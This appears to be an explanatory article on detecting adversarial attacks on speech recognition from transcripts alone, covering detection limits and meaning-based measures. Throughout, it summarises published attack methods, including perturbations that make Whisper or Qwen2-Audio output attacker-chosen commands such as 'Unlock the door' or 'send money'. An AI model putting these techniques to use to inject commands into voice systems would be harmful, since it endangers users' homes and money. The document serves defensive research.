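# Detecting adversarial attacks on speech recognition from the transcript alone

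## Speech recognition, adversarial audio and transcript-only detection

Automatic speech recognition is the conversion of spoken language into text by computer. Programs that do this, called recognisers, are used in voice assistants, live captions, dictation software and companies' written records of customer calls. Recognisers make ordinary mistakes, but a person can also make them output words that nobody spoke by carefully altering a recording, often so slightly that listeners notice little or nothing. Researchers call this an adversarial attack.

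A defender can look for traces of an attack in the audio, but a transcript-only detector has to judge from the words alone whether somebody tampered with the recording. It receives one finished transcript, with no audio, no data from inside the recogniser and no second transcription for comparison. It must distinguish attacked transcripts, which come from audio that somebody altered to cause a wrong transcription, from clean transcripts, which come from unmanipulated audio. Much of the difficulty is that clean transcripts also contain the recogniser's ordinary mistakes.

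### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 for each second of speech, that trace the sound wave. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how a recogniser usually turns these numbers into text. The recogniser filters out noise, cuts the signal into short overlapping frames and measures the energy in each frame at different frequencies. An acoustic model then estimates which speech sounds or characters the frames contain. Finally, a language model computes how probable different word sequences are and uses the context to choose between words that sound alike.

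The middle step is easiest to see in DeepSpeech, a neural recogniser that Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe and then attack in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. DeepSpeech divides each second of audio into 50 frames. For every frame it outputs a probability for each letter, for the space and for a special blank symbol. Choosing one symbol per frame gives a path, which becomes text when repeated symbols are merged and the blanks are then deleted. With a dash for the blank, the path "h h e – l l – l o" becomes "h e – l – l o" and then "hello". The blank between the l's preserves the double letter. Many paths reduce to the same text, so the probability of a phrase is the sum of the probabilities of all its paths. The recogniser uses an approximate search to look for the most probable phrase, because an exact search would take far too long.

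The standard measure of the result is the word error rate, for which Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, give the usual formula:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the correct text. Suppose someone says "turn off the lights in the kitchen" and the recogniser outputs "turn of lights in the kitchen now". It substituted "of" for "off", deleted the first "the" and inserted "now". The correct text has seven words, so three errors give a rate of about 43%. The rate can exceed 100% because the number of inserted words has no limit.

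A transcript-only detector cannot compute this measure, because doing so requires the correct text. The measure also counts word errors without regard to meaning. For example, transcribing "do not unlock the door" as "do unlock the door" reverses the instruction, but it is only one deletion in five words, an error rate of 20%.

Comparing word error rates with and without a language model also shows how much of a recogniser's accuracy comes from knowledge of language rather than sound. Huynh and colleagues collect results for one type of network on recordings of read newspaper text. Its error rate was 27.3% with no linguistic information, 13.5% with a language model that considers pairs of words, and 8.2% with one that considers runs of three words.

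Newer recognisers no longer keep their language knowledge in a separate part that an engineer can remove. Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser, generates its transcript one word fragment at a time, basing each fragment on the audio and the text so far. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attribute to Whisper a strong implicit language model, which can use the surrounding words to override a corrupted stretch of sound. Other designs use a large language model to write the transcript. In the typical arrangement, described in *Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026), a speech encoder turns the audio into a sequence of vectors, a projector shortens that sequence and maps it into the space the language model uses for text, and the language model generates the transcript from the result.

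All this machinery improves transcripts, but it favours fluent text whether or not someone has tampered with the audio. A successful attack on a modern recogniser may therefore produce a fluent but wrong sentence rather than garbled text.

### The attack of 2018

Carlini and Wagner showed how to make a recogniser output a phrase of the attacker's choosing. Write x for the original recording, δ for the perturbation (the small change to the waveform) and t for the phrase the attacker wants. Ideally one would look for the quietest δ that makes the recogniser output exactly t. That condition is all-or-nothing, and gradient descent, the method of repeated small improvements that also trains neural networks, copes badly with it. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with something that changes smoothly:

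minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

The term ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the waveform, and it keeps the perturbation small. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that DeepSpeech assigns to the phrase t for the altered recording, so it falls as that phrase becomes more probable. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms. The constraint caps the peak loudness of the perturbation, in decibels, relative to that of the recording. The attacker starts with a high cap τ, finds a perturbation that works, then lowers the cap and repeats the search until they can find no solution.

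The attacker keeps the recogniser's network fixed and adjusts the recording until the network produces the wrong text. This reverses training, in which engineers adjust the network until it produces the right text for a fixed set of recordings.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of speech, and picked ten incorrect target transcriptions at random for each. The attack produced the exact target transcription every time. The perturbation was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak amplitude was roughly a thirty-fifth of the recording's. They compare this to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. One attack took about an hour on a single graphics card of the time. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, which took somewhat more distortion. Making it transcribe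 a spoken sentence as silence took less distortion and left no text for a transcript-only detector to examine.

For detection from text, it matters that the objective has no term for how the target t reads. The optimisation runs the same way whether t is a string of unrelated words or an ordinary sentence. Distortion increases by about a tenth of a decibel for each extra character in t, but it doesn't depend on whether t makes sense.

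In 2018, the attack required complete knowledge of the recogniser. It worked on digital files but failed when the audio was played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. Adding a little random noise to the altered file also defeated it, unless the attacker designed the perturbation to withstand noise, which made it about 10 decibels louder.

An adversarial perturbation causes errors because it is optimised to do so, not because it is loud enough to drown out the speech. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) compared random noise with an optimised perturbation under the same amplitude limit, using a small version of Whisper and a thousand audiobook recordings. The error rate was 5.3% on the untouched audio, 5.5% with random noise and 76.8% with the optimised perturbation.

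### Kinds of attack, and where they stand now

Carlini and Wagner's attack is targeted, meaning that it is meant to produce one particular transcript. An untargeted attack only has to make the transcript wrong. Carlini and Wagner were too quick to call untargeted attacks on speech usually uninteresting on the grounds that a misspelt word does an attacker little good. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, point out that an uploader could use one to get hateful speech past a filter that checks transcripts. They also note that untargeted attacks are much easier, because random sentences or gibberish will do.

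Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the recogniser. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the recogniser's internals and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals, and a grey-box attacker has partial access. A common black-box method is transfer, in which the attacker optimises a perturbation on an openly available model and then uses it on the closed target model.

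White-box targeted attacks worked on Whisper soon after its release. Olivier and Raj adapted the 2018 method and made Whisper transcribe between 53% and 100% of recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com", depending on the version of the model, though they tried only 17 recordings on each. By the end of 2025, an attacker no longer needed a new perturbation for every recording. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, a language model that takes audio through Whisper's encoder, with access to the encoder but not to the language model behind it. They computed one reusable perturbation for each of three commands, and average success, again by exact match, ranged from 72.8% to 92.6%. One of the commands was "Unlock the door", which is an ordinary sentence as text.

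Untargeted attacks now work on commercial recognisers whose internals the attacker never sees. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) raised the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-transcribe from 2.2% to 46.1%. Keeping a recogniser private is weak protection if it was built by further training a public one. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) optimised perturbations on public models and tested them on versions further trained in Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The average error rate of those versions rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

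Adversarial perturbations do not always transfer between recognisers. Xie and colleagues found that perturbations built against Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which differ in design from Whisper, changed a small Whisper model's error rate by no more than about 1.5 percentage points. They suggest Whisper's implicit language model as one of several likely reasons.

Targeted attacks are still unreliable when played over the air. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026), one attack audio that took 11.5 hours to compute produced the exact target in four of ten playbacks. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), a perturbation that triggered the phrase "Hey Qwen" worked every time on unmodified audio, but a phone recording of it stopped working after any change in sample rate.

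### What a detector may have to work with

A detector can have access to four kinds of evidence. The richest is the audio, where a perturbation may leave physical traces, such as high-frequency energy when nobody is speaking. Next are the recogniser's probabilities, which may show how close other transcripts came to being chosen. The third kind is several transcripts of the same utterance, from different recognisers or from altered copies of the recording. The detector can compare these for disagreement, which Chen and colleagues describe as a defence in its own right. The fourth is a single transcript alone.

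Published classifications are coarser than this. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and similar systems, divides defences into those that moderate the input and those that moderate the output. It lists MVP-EARS, a 2019 detector that compares transcripts from several recognisers, under output moderation. That category is too broad here, because a detector with two transcripts can check whether they conflict, while a detector with one can only check whether the text makes sense, in itself or in its setting.

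Detectors often rely on the transcript alone because nothing else is available. An organisation investigating an incident months later may have transcripts but no recordings. Closed commercial services, among which Chen and colleagues name Google Cloud Speech-to-Text and Amazon Transcribe, don't give customers access to their internals, and a program that uses their output may receive only the text. A company may also prefer not to keep recordings for privacy reasons, since a voice identifies its speaker in a way that typed text usually doesn't. Checking the text with a small classifier also adds very little cost, whereas a second transcription means running a recogniser again on every utterance.

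A transcript-only detector gives the same result for the same words, however they were produced. If an attack produces "unlock the door" and a resident also says "unlock the door", no classifier can tell the two transcripts apart without further context.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors output a score, and an operator picks a threshold above which a transcript counts as suspicious. The true positive rate is the share of attacked transcripts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean transcripts that it flags. If a test contains 100 attacked and 1,000 clean transcripts, and the detector flags 80 of the attacked and 50 of the clean, the rates are 80% and 5%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

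The AUC, or "area under the curve", summarizes performance over all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if three attacked transcripts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the attacked transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

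A detector's AUC depends on the attack it is tested against. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, a student poster by Parveez, reports tests of four detectors that all need the audio. One of them totals the energy at low frequencies. On Whisper, its AUC was 0.516 against the Carlini and Wagner attack, which is close to chance, and 0.961 against an attack called AdvReverb. Another detector, which measures high-frequency energy in the gaps between speech, scored 0.88 and 0.534 on the same two attacks.

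A detector can also have a high AUC and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. If a service handles 100,000 clean utterances and ten attacked ones a day, a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate would raise about 1,009 alarms a day, of which nine would be real. It is therefore worth checking the true positive rate at a false positive rate low enough for the job, alongside the AUC.

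## How much an attacked transcript can differ from a clean one

Some attacks make a recogniser output text that ordinary speech almost never produces, and a good detector can catch those. Others make it output things people say every day, and the words then don't reveal the attack. How well a transcript-only detector can perform therefore depends on how much attacked and clean transcripts overlap, and a short calculation gives the exact limit for a given overlap.

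### The limit on every detector

Let P be the distribution of clean transcripts in one setting, such as a company's voice assistant. P gives each possible text the probability that the recogniser outputs it for a random unmanipulated utterance. Let Q be the corresponding distribution for attacked transcripts. The total variation (TV) distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of texts. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no text can come from both.

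Any detector with a fixed threshold divides the possible texts into a set A that it flags and a remainder that it lets through. Its true positive rate is the probability of A under Q, and its false positive rate is the probability of A under P. Since TV is the largest such difference over all sets of texts,

true positive rate − false positive rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV

The best possible detector flags every text that is more probable under Q than under P, and for that detector the difference equals TV. The derivation doesn't depend on how the detector works, so the same limit applies to a simple word-count model and to the largest language model, though a better model can come closer to it.

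The same inequality limits the AUC. At a false positive rate of x, the true positive rate can be at most x + TV, and it can never exceed 1. The ceiling on the curve therefore rises in a straight line until x reaches 1 − TV and is flat from there on. Adding up the area under it gives

AUC ≤ (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Sadasivan and colleagues published this bound in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) for detectors that try to tell machine-written text from human writing. It applies unchanged to attacked and clean transcripts, because the proof doesn't depend on where the two distributions come from. For example, an AUC of 0.95 requires a TV of at least about 0.68.

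Suppose that 30% of attacks produce garbled text that clean audio never yields, and the other 70% produce text distributed exactly like clean transcripts. Garbled text then has probability 0.3 among attacked transcripts and 0 among clean ones. No other set of texts has a larger difference in probability, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.3. The best possible detector can catch 30% of attacks with no false alarms. To catch more, it has to flag ordinary text, and it then flags clean transcripts at the same rate as the remaining attacks. Its AUC is 0.65 (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), because garbled transcripts always score above clean ones and the other attacked transcripts do so half the time.

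For a TV of 0.3, the formula gives a slightly higher limit of 0.755. A detector could reach this limit if, in addition, 30% of clean transcripts were of a kind that attacks never produce, so that it could clear them with certainty.

Nobody knows P or Q exactly, but testing a detector gives a lower bound on TV. If a detector flags 80% of attacked and 5% of clean transcripts, then TV is at least 0.75 for that attack and those speakers, apart from sampling error. A poor result doesn't show that TV is small, because the detector may be bad.

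Real attacks produce a mixture of different kinds of output. The mixture's TV from P is at most the average of each kind's TV from P, weighted by how common that kind is, so we can examine each kind's contribution separately.

### Garbled text

Garbled transcripts are the most promising target for a detector. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, produced some by removing sound rather than adding it. Their attack splits a recording into components, such as its separate frequencies, discards the weakest and reassembles the rest. People can still understand the result, but recognisers mistranscribe it because they depend on the discarded parts. In the example that gives the paper its title, a recogniser transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville", the name of a town in Florida.

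In one experiment, Abdullah and colleagues altered a single speech sound in each sentence, lasting about 31 milliseconds on average. Google's recogniser then transcribed "The emperor had a mean temper" as "syempre Hanuman Temple", and "then the choreographer must arbitrate" as "Democrat ographer must arbitrate". Errors spread to later words because a recogniser uses the words it has already transcribed to predict the next ones. They estimate that one altered sound causes errors in about two of the next ten words on Google's recogniser, and about seven on Wit, a service owned by Facebook.

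A spell-checker would flag "ographer". The emperor's sentence is harder to flag, because "syempre" is Filipino for "of course" and many real temples are named after the Hindu god Hanuman. A service with users in Manila or Delhi may well have these words in its clean transcripts. Strange text is evidence of an attack only to the extent that attacks produce it more often than clean speech does. Measures such as perplexity show only how improbable a text is under a language model, not whether it is more common in attacks than in clean speech.

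Some clean speech is also transcribed as garble, which affects false alarms more than TV. Suppose that in the example above 2% of clean transcripts are garbled in the same way as the attacked ones. Then 2% of the attacked transcripts that otherwise resemble clean ones are garbled too, so a detector that flags all garble catches 31.4% of attacks and flags 2% of clean transcripts. TV falls only from 0.3 to 0.294, but a service with 100,000 clean and ten attacked transcripts a day would now get about 2,000 false alarms a day while catching about three attacks.

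### Fluent sentences chosen by the attacker

Even when a targeted attack produces ordinary sentences, TV is close to zero only if those sentences are about as frequent in attacks as in clean speech. Suppose an attacker always makes the recogniser write "unlock the door", and that this command makes up 0.5% of clean transcripts. TV is then 0.995, and a detector that flags every "unlock the door" catches all the attacks with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

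Such a detector is still nearly useless. With the same daily traffic, it would flag 510 transcripts, 500 of them from people who wanted to open their door. It also has to know the attacker's phrase in advance. The limit assumes perfect knowledge of P and Q, but a real detector has to learn about Q from attacks that somebody has already collected. Olivier and Raj used the single phrase "OK Google, browse to evil.com" in their targeted attacks on Whisper, and a classifier trained on such data could score almost perfectly by memorising it. That score would not measure how well the classifier detects the next attack, which may use a fluent command chosen on purpose.

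If an attacker's commands follow the same frequencies as the owner's, TV is exactly zero, and the only mismatch is between the sound and the text. *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues) describes an attack that creates this mismatch without adding noise. A generative model changes the prosody of a recording, meaning its pitch, rhythm and loudness, while a human still hears the same words. The attacker needs only transcripts from the recogniser. A search procedure tries different versions of the prosody and keeps those that bring the transcript closer to the target.

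Part of the search compares how words sound, because recognisers are more easily led to confuse words that sound alike. An attack of this kind succeeds when a listener hears, say, "wipe the floor" and the recogniser writes "open the door". Both are normal instructions, so someone who reads only "open the door" has no reason to suspect that the speaker said something else. Yu and colleagues report an average success rate of 84.9% against five recognisers.

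An attack can even use meaningless speech. In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* (2018), Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith played the assistant sequences of nonsense sounds, and it mistook some of them for ordinary commands. Anybody in the room would have noticed something odd, but the transcripts of those commands were good English.

### Missing and shortened text

An attack can also produce an empty transcript. When Abdullah and colleagues sent 266 attacked recordings to Google's recogniser, it returned no transcription for 20% of them. If 20% of attacked transcripts and 1% of clean ones are empty, flagging every empty transcript adds 19 percentage points to the difference between the share of attacked transcripts flagged and the share of clean ones flagged. A detector that uses only the transcript can't gain more than that from empty transcripts, because they are all identical.

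Some attacks, such as Muting Whisper, are designed to produce an empty transcript. Muting Whisper plays a prepared sound before the speech, and the same sound works for many recordings. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an error rate of 99.52% for this attack on a small version of Whisper, close to the 100% that results when a recogniser omits every word. TV is close to 1 for this attack if clean audio seldom gives an empty transcript, but lower if microphones often switch on by mistake and record a quiet room. Knowing that somebody spoke for eight seconds would often distinguish an attack from a quiet room, but that information comes from the audio.

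Shortened text is harder to spot than missing text. If "send the money on Friday if they have signed the contract" loses its second half, the rest is still a complete and sensible instruction. A cut in the middle of a phrase is more visible, though people also break off in mid-sentence, and recording software sometimes stops too early. Wong and Shen (2025) found in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* that aiming to suppress only part of Whisper's output, instead of all of it, also made the attack harder to hear.

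In the two examples that Abdullah and colleagues give for Wit, the attacked transcripts are much shorter than the original sentences but still fluent. Wit transcribed "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year" as "nope" and "masquerade parties tax one's imagination" as "stop". Both transcripts are very inaccurate by any measure, since nearly every word is gone. But they are also common replies to a voice assistant, so on such a service they would add very little to TV.

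### One changed word

The smallest successful attack changes one word. Zhang and colleagues print several transcripts of the sentence "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home". Under E2E-VGuard, a perturbation method designed to protect recordings from voice cloning, a large version of Whisper transcribed "she" as "he". With random noise, the same recogniser transcribed "roaming" as "blooming". Each transcript has one wrong word in ten. A detector that looks for odd wording would be more likely to flag the "blooming" transcript, even though the random noise was not an attack.

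The wrong words in an attacked transcript tend to sound like the right ones. Abdullah and colleagues found that altering a vowel caused errors more often than altering other speech sounds. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (Dar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports systematic confusions in targeted attacks on DeepSpeech, such as vowels drifting towards the neutral one at the start of "about" and one consonant replacing another. A classifier could in principle learn these patterns. But a detector with a single transcript has no original words to compare it with, and ordinary recognition errors also replace words with similar-sounding ones.

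A one-word change usually adds almost nothing to the total variation distance (TV) between attacked and clean transcripts, unless the new word clashes with the rest of the sentence. It can still change the meaning a lot, for example when a hidden trigger built into a recogniser makes it insert a "not". An attack that kept turning "she" into "he" would shift the frequencies of the two words, which someone comparing thousands of transcripts might notice. The TV for n independent transcripts from the same source can be up to n times the TV for one, but a detector that judges each transcript alone can't benefit from this increase.

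### What the untargeted attacks of 2026 do to transcripts

Untargeted attacks don't aim for a particular wrong transcript, and three attacks from 2026 show how much the resulting text can vary.

Xie and colleagues' Semantic Gambit attack works on live speech. The attacker's software records and transcribes the first second or more of an utterance, and a language model predicts the words likely to follow. A small neural network then uses the recording and the predicted words to generate a perturbation for three seconds of upcoming speech. At the strongest setting, the error rate of the recogniser wav2vec 2.0 rose from 2.05% to 35.63%. That setting assumes no delay between listening and attacking, but the software needed about two thirds of a second. With a one-second delay, the error rate was 18.89%.

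Because the perturbation lasts only three seconds, a long transcript can be damaged in the middle but correct at the beginning and end. At the strongest setting, the median error rate was 93.3% for utterances of 6 to 15 words and 27.2% for longer ones. For 23.5% of the recordings, the error rate rose by less than ten percentage points. If the transcripts of those recordings are indistinguishable from clean ones, TV cannot exceed 0.765, even if all the others are obviously garbled. Wav2vec 2.0 writes text letter by letter, so some of the errors are probably non-words, but the paper includes no transcripts to confirm this.

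Liao and colleagues convert the recording into the internal features of a speech model, shift those features so that a small Whisper model gives the correct text a low probability, and turn the result back into sound with a vocoder, a network that synthesises speech. Whisper's error rate rose from 4.75% to 75.43%. Volunteers who transcribed the altered audio by hand had an error rate of 5.47%, so people could still understand the words. The attack also worked when the audio was played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a phone microphone. In that test, on 100 utterances from three speakers, the error rate was 78.23%, compared with 7.45% for unaltered recordings played the same way.

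Zhang and colleagues' results on GPT-4o-mini-transcribe come from a method called T-SemAttack, which changes a recording so that several public speech models represent it as differently as possible from the original. The change is meant to make other recognisers fail too, on the assumption that they represent speech in similar ways. The perturbation is audible, and the T-SemAttack paper compares it to the background noise of a café or a street.

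The table gives error rates for the three attacks on read English speech. The same recognisers have error rates between about 2% and 5% on clean audio, where the papers report them.

| Attack | Recogniser | Word error rate under attack | Did the attacker use this model to build the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Gambit (Xie and colleagues) | wav2vec 2.0 Large | 35.6% | Yes |
| Semantic Gambit | HuBERT Large | 19.1% | No |
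| Feature-vocoder attack (Liao and colleagues) | Whisper-small | 75.4% | Yes |
| Feature-vocoder attack | Whisper-large | 53.0% | No |
| Feature-vocoder attack | wav2vec 2.0 | 42.1% | No |
| T-SemAttack (Zhang and colleagues) | Whisper Large | 111.4% | Yes |
| T-SemAttack | VibeVoice-ASR | 63.6% | No |
| T-SemAttack | Qwen3-ASR | 27.4% | No |
| T-SemAttack | Doubao (commercial) | 20.0% | No |

T-SemAttack gives examples of the inserted words that can push an error rate above 100%. For the sentence about the park, Whisper produced "and olympics and are on the path to a free world home", followed by "have fun watching people?" three times in a row. A detector could flag the repetition alone, but it would have to allow for Whisper sometimes inventing words without any attack, which Xie and colleagues noticed on short stretches of clean audio.

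Other recognisers produced smoother text. One recording contains a sentence about noticing a room's acoustics while trying to enjoy a snack. Under T-SemAttack, VibeVoice-ASR turned it into a string of short remarks that starts with "i never know where to leave" and ends with "i hope you do not think it is too late". Qwen3-ASR produced "i remember we are going to coast beach in lantau", followed by text about a green map and a computer. Nearly all the words are real English, and most runs of four or five words read naturally, but the parts do not belong together, so a detector would have to judge the sentence as a whole.

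Qwen3-ASR's transcript of the unaltered recording also contains a garbled phrase, "a room is coziest than when". Even the reference transcript that Zhang and colleagues used for scoring has "a room is acoustics", apparently because a clean-up program expanded "room's" to "room is". A classifier that treats bad grammar as a sign of attack would flag both and might miss the attacked transcript about the trip to Lantau. These are single examples that the researchers picked, so they don't show how common each kind of output is.

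Word error rate does not distinguish between these kinds of transcript either. A blank transcript, one that repeats the same phrase, and an ordinary sentence about something else can all score around 100%, yet the ordinary sentence may contribute nothing to the total variation distance (TV) between attacked and clean transcripts. Estimating how well a transcript-only detector could perform against these attacks would require many attacked transcripts, along with clean transcripts from the same recognisers.

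## What semantic inconsistency means and how it is measured

Word error rate can't distinguish a repeated phrase from an ordinary sentence about the wrong thing, so a detector needs a measure related to meaning. Speech recognition researchers often call such measures "semantic", but they use the word for several different things.

Suppose a customer phones about a late parcel and says "i'd like it sent to my office". An attack might make the recogniser write "i'd lie kit cent to my of fists", which makes no sense in any conversation and can be detected from the words alone. It might instead produce "the penguins are nesting early this year", which is good English but has nothing to do with the parcel, so detecting it requires the context of the call. Or it might produce "i'd like it sent to my brother", which is also good English and fits the call, but is wrong. Detecting that error would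 require a record of what the customer really said, which a deployed detector doesn't have.

Experiments mostly report differences from what the speaker said, because researchers have the true text. A paper can therefore report a lot of "semantic" damage from an attack whose transcripts read perfectly well. Some papers use the word even more loosely. Zhang and colleagues use "semantic" in T-SemAttack to refer to speech models' internal representations, and they measure the damage to the transcripts only by word error rate.

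### Text that makes no sense in itself

The usual measure of how odd a text looks is perplexity. A language model gives each word wᵢ a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity averages these over the N words of the text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

If every word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. N is usually the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

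Perplexity is an average over all the words in a transcript, so it doesn't show which words are unlikely. *Text vectorization via transformer-based language models and n-gram perplexities* (2023) points out that a good text with one unlikely word can score the same as a text whose words are all equally likely. For example, if nine words in a ten-word transcript have probability 0.1 and one has 0.00001, the perplexity is about 25, the same as for ten words with probability 0.04 each. A detector can tell the two apart by also checking the lowest word probability, which is 0.00001 in the first and 0.04 in the second. It can also look for the run of three or four words with the lowest average log probability, which helps when an attack damages only part of a long transcript.

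A model that reads from left to right judges each word before it has seen the rest of the sentence. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, instead hide one word at a time and let the model estimate its probability from the words on both sides. *SLING* (2022), a test of language models' knowledge of Chinese, gives the formula for the resulting pseudo-perplexity:

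pseudo-perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | all the other words))

Salazar and colleagues used scores of this kind to choose between a recogniser's candidate transcripts, which cut its word error rate by 30%. This helps users but makes detection harder, because a recogniser that works this way has already rejected many of the odd-looking candidates.

Perplexity is also a poor guide to whether a text makes sense. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-2 to score 2,786 texts from carefully edited Wikipedia articles. All should have had low perplexity, but most of those under 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000. "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity" scored 187.9. Together with another sentence about Nero, it scored 60.6.

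Voice commands are much shorter than the ten-word transcript above. The assistant recordings used in *Semantic Distance* (Kim, Arora and colleagues, 2021) averaged three words per utterance. If one word of a three-word command has probability 0.00001 and the other two have 0.1, the perplexity is about 215, compared with 25 for the ten-word transcript. One unusual name can thus make a short command look very suspicious.

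Missing punctuation raises perplexity too. When Wang and colleagues removed the last punctuation mark from each text, the average perplexity rose from 169 to 280, and when they removed all punctuation it rose to 690. A few extreme texts probably account for much of these averages, since the standard deviations are several times larger. Still, some recognisers output no punctuation, and a threshold chosen on edited prose would flag many of their clean transcripts.

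Repetition has the opposite effect. Repeating the last ten tokens of each text three times lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 14 (on a slightly different selection of texts). *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes the same problem in a newer model, Llama 3.1, which gives a word a high probability of appearing again once it has appeared twenty times in a row. A transcript in which Whisper writes "have fun watching people?" three times may therefore have a low perplexity, so a detector should count repeated phrases separately.

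### Text that does not fit its context

The context c of a transcript can include the earlier turns of a conversation, the task or what the same speaker said before. The simplest way to measure fit is to let the language model read the context first:

perplexity in context = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | c, w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

Another useful measure is log p(t | c) − log p(t), which compares the probability of the whole text t with and without the context c. Suppose a model gives "it's the blue one" a probability of one in a million on its own and one in ten thousand after "which bag is yours?", so the context makes the text a hundred times more likely. If the context had made it a hundred times less likely, something might be wrong. This comparison penalizes rare words less than perplexity alone does. For example, the name of an uncommon drug is improbable anywhere, but less so in a call to a pharmacy.

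A cheaper method uses sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a whole text, often by averaging the lists it has computed for the individual tokens. Texts with related meanings should get similar lists. For two embeddings u and v, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A detector could compute one embedding for the transcript and one for the conversation so far, and flag transcripts with a low similarity. This would probably catch the transcript about penguins. But *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) explains that the similarity mainly reflects the topic and overlooks negation. "Cancel the delivery" and "don't cancel the delivery" are both about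 the parcel, so both would pass.

The context can also include the audio, but a detector that uses it no longer works from the transcript alone. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* reports perplexities of this kind, which are easy to mistake for scores of the text alone. Qwen2-Audio, the model under attack, computed them for its own output, given the audio and a written instruction to transcribe it. The test used an untargeted attack on 2,000 four-second audiobook clips.

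| Noise added to the clip | Average perplexity | Outputs above the clean 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.16 | 1% (by definition) |
| Random, quiet | 1.25 | 5.65% |
| Adversarial, quiet | 1.81 | 15.45% |
| Random, ten times the amplitude | 1.35 | 17.15% |
| Adversarial, ten times the amplitude | 10.26 | 62.75% |

The last column is the paper's measure of attack success, but it also shows how well a detector with that threshold would work. The detector would catch about 63% of the louder attacks, but it would also wrongly flag 1% of noiseless clips and 17% of clips with random noise of similar loudness.

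Individual examples show that these scores depend little on the text's fluency. Qwen2-Audio transcribed one clean clip as "A man on the well", with a perplexity of 1.26. Under attack, its output was "Easier said than done", with a perplexity of 35.4. A text-only model would almost certainly assign the familiar idiom a lower perplexity than the clean transcript, so the high score presumably reflects a mismatch between the words and the sound.

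These figures can't be carried over to phrases an attacker chooses. In the targeted attack, the attacker adjusts the audio to minimise this same perplexity for a phrase such as "Hey Qwen, send money to X", so a successful attack should produce a low perplexity. For those phrases, the paper reports success rates but not perplexities.

### Text that differs from what the speaker said

Researchers who know the true text, called the reference, can compare its embedding with the transcript's. Kim and colleagues call the result semantic distance, or SemDist:

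SemDist = 1 − cosine similarity(reference, transcript)

The paper's example is the sentence "This is a cat". The transcripts "This is the cat" and "This is a cap" each get one word in four wrong, so both have a word error rate of 25%. SemDist is 0.0077 for "the cat" and 0.0157 for "a cap", which matches the intuition that "a cap" is the worse mistake.

In another, less reassuring example of theirs, the transcript "heat is so cute" has a SemDist of 0.0112 from "she is so cute", while "he is so cute" has a SemDist of only 0.0031. The second transcript makes more sense, but it refers to a different person.

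SemDist and word error rate generally rise together. Kim and colleagues found correlations of 0.72 for dictation and 0.65 for assistant commands. In *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two transcripts better matched a reference in meaning, fluency and ease of understanding. When the judges were unanimous, the transcript they chose had the lower word error rate 75.5% of the time and the lower letter error rate 86.3% of the time. The best version of SemDist agreed with the judges slightly more often than letter error rate did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

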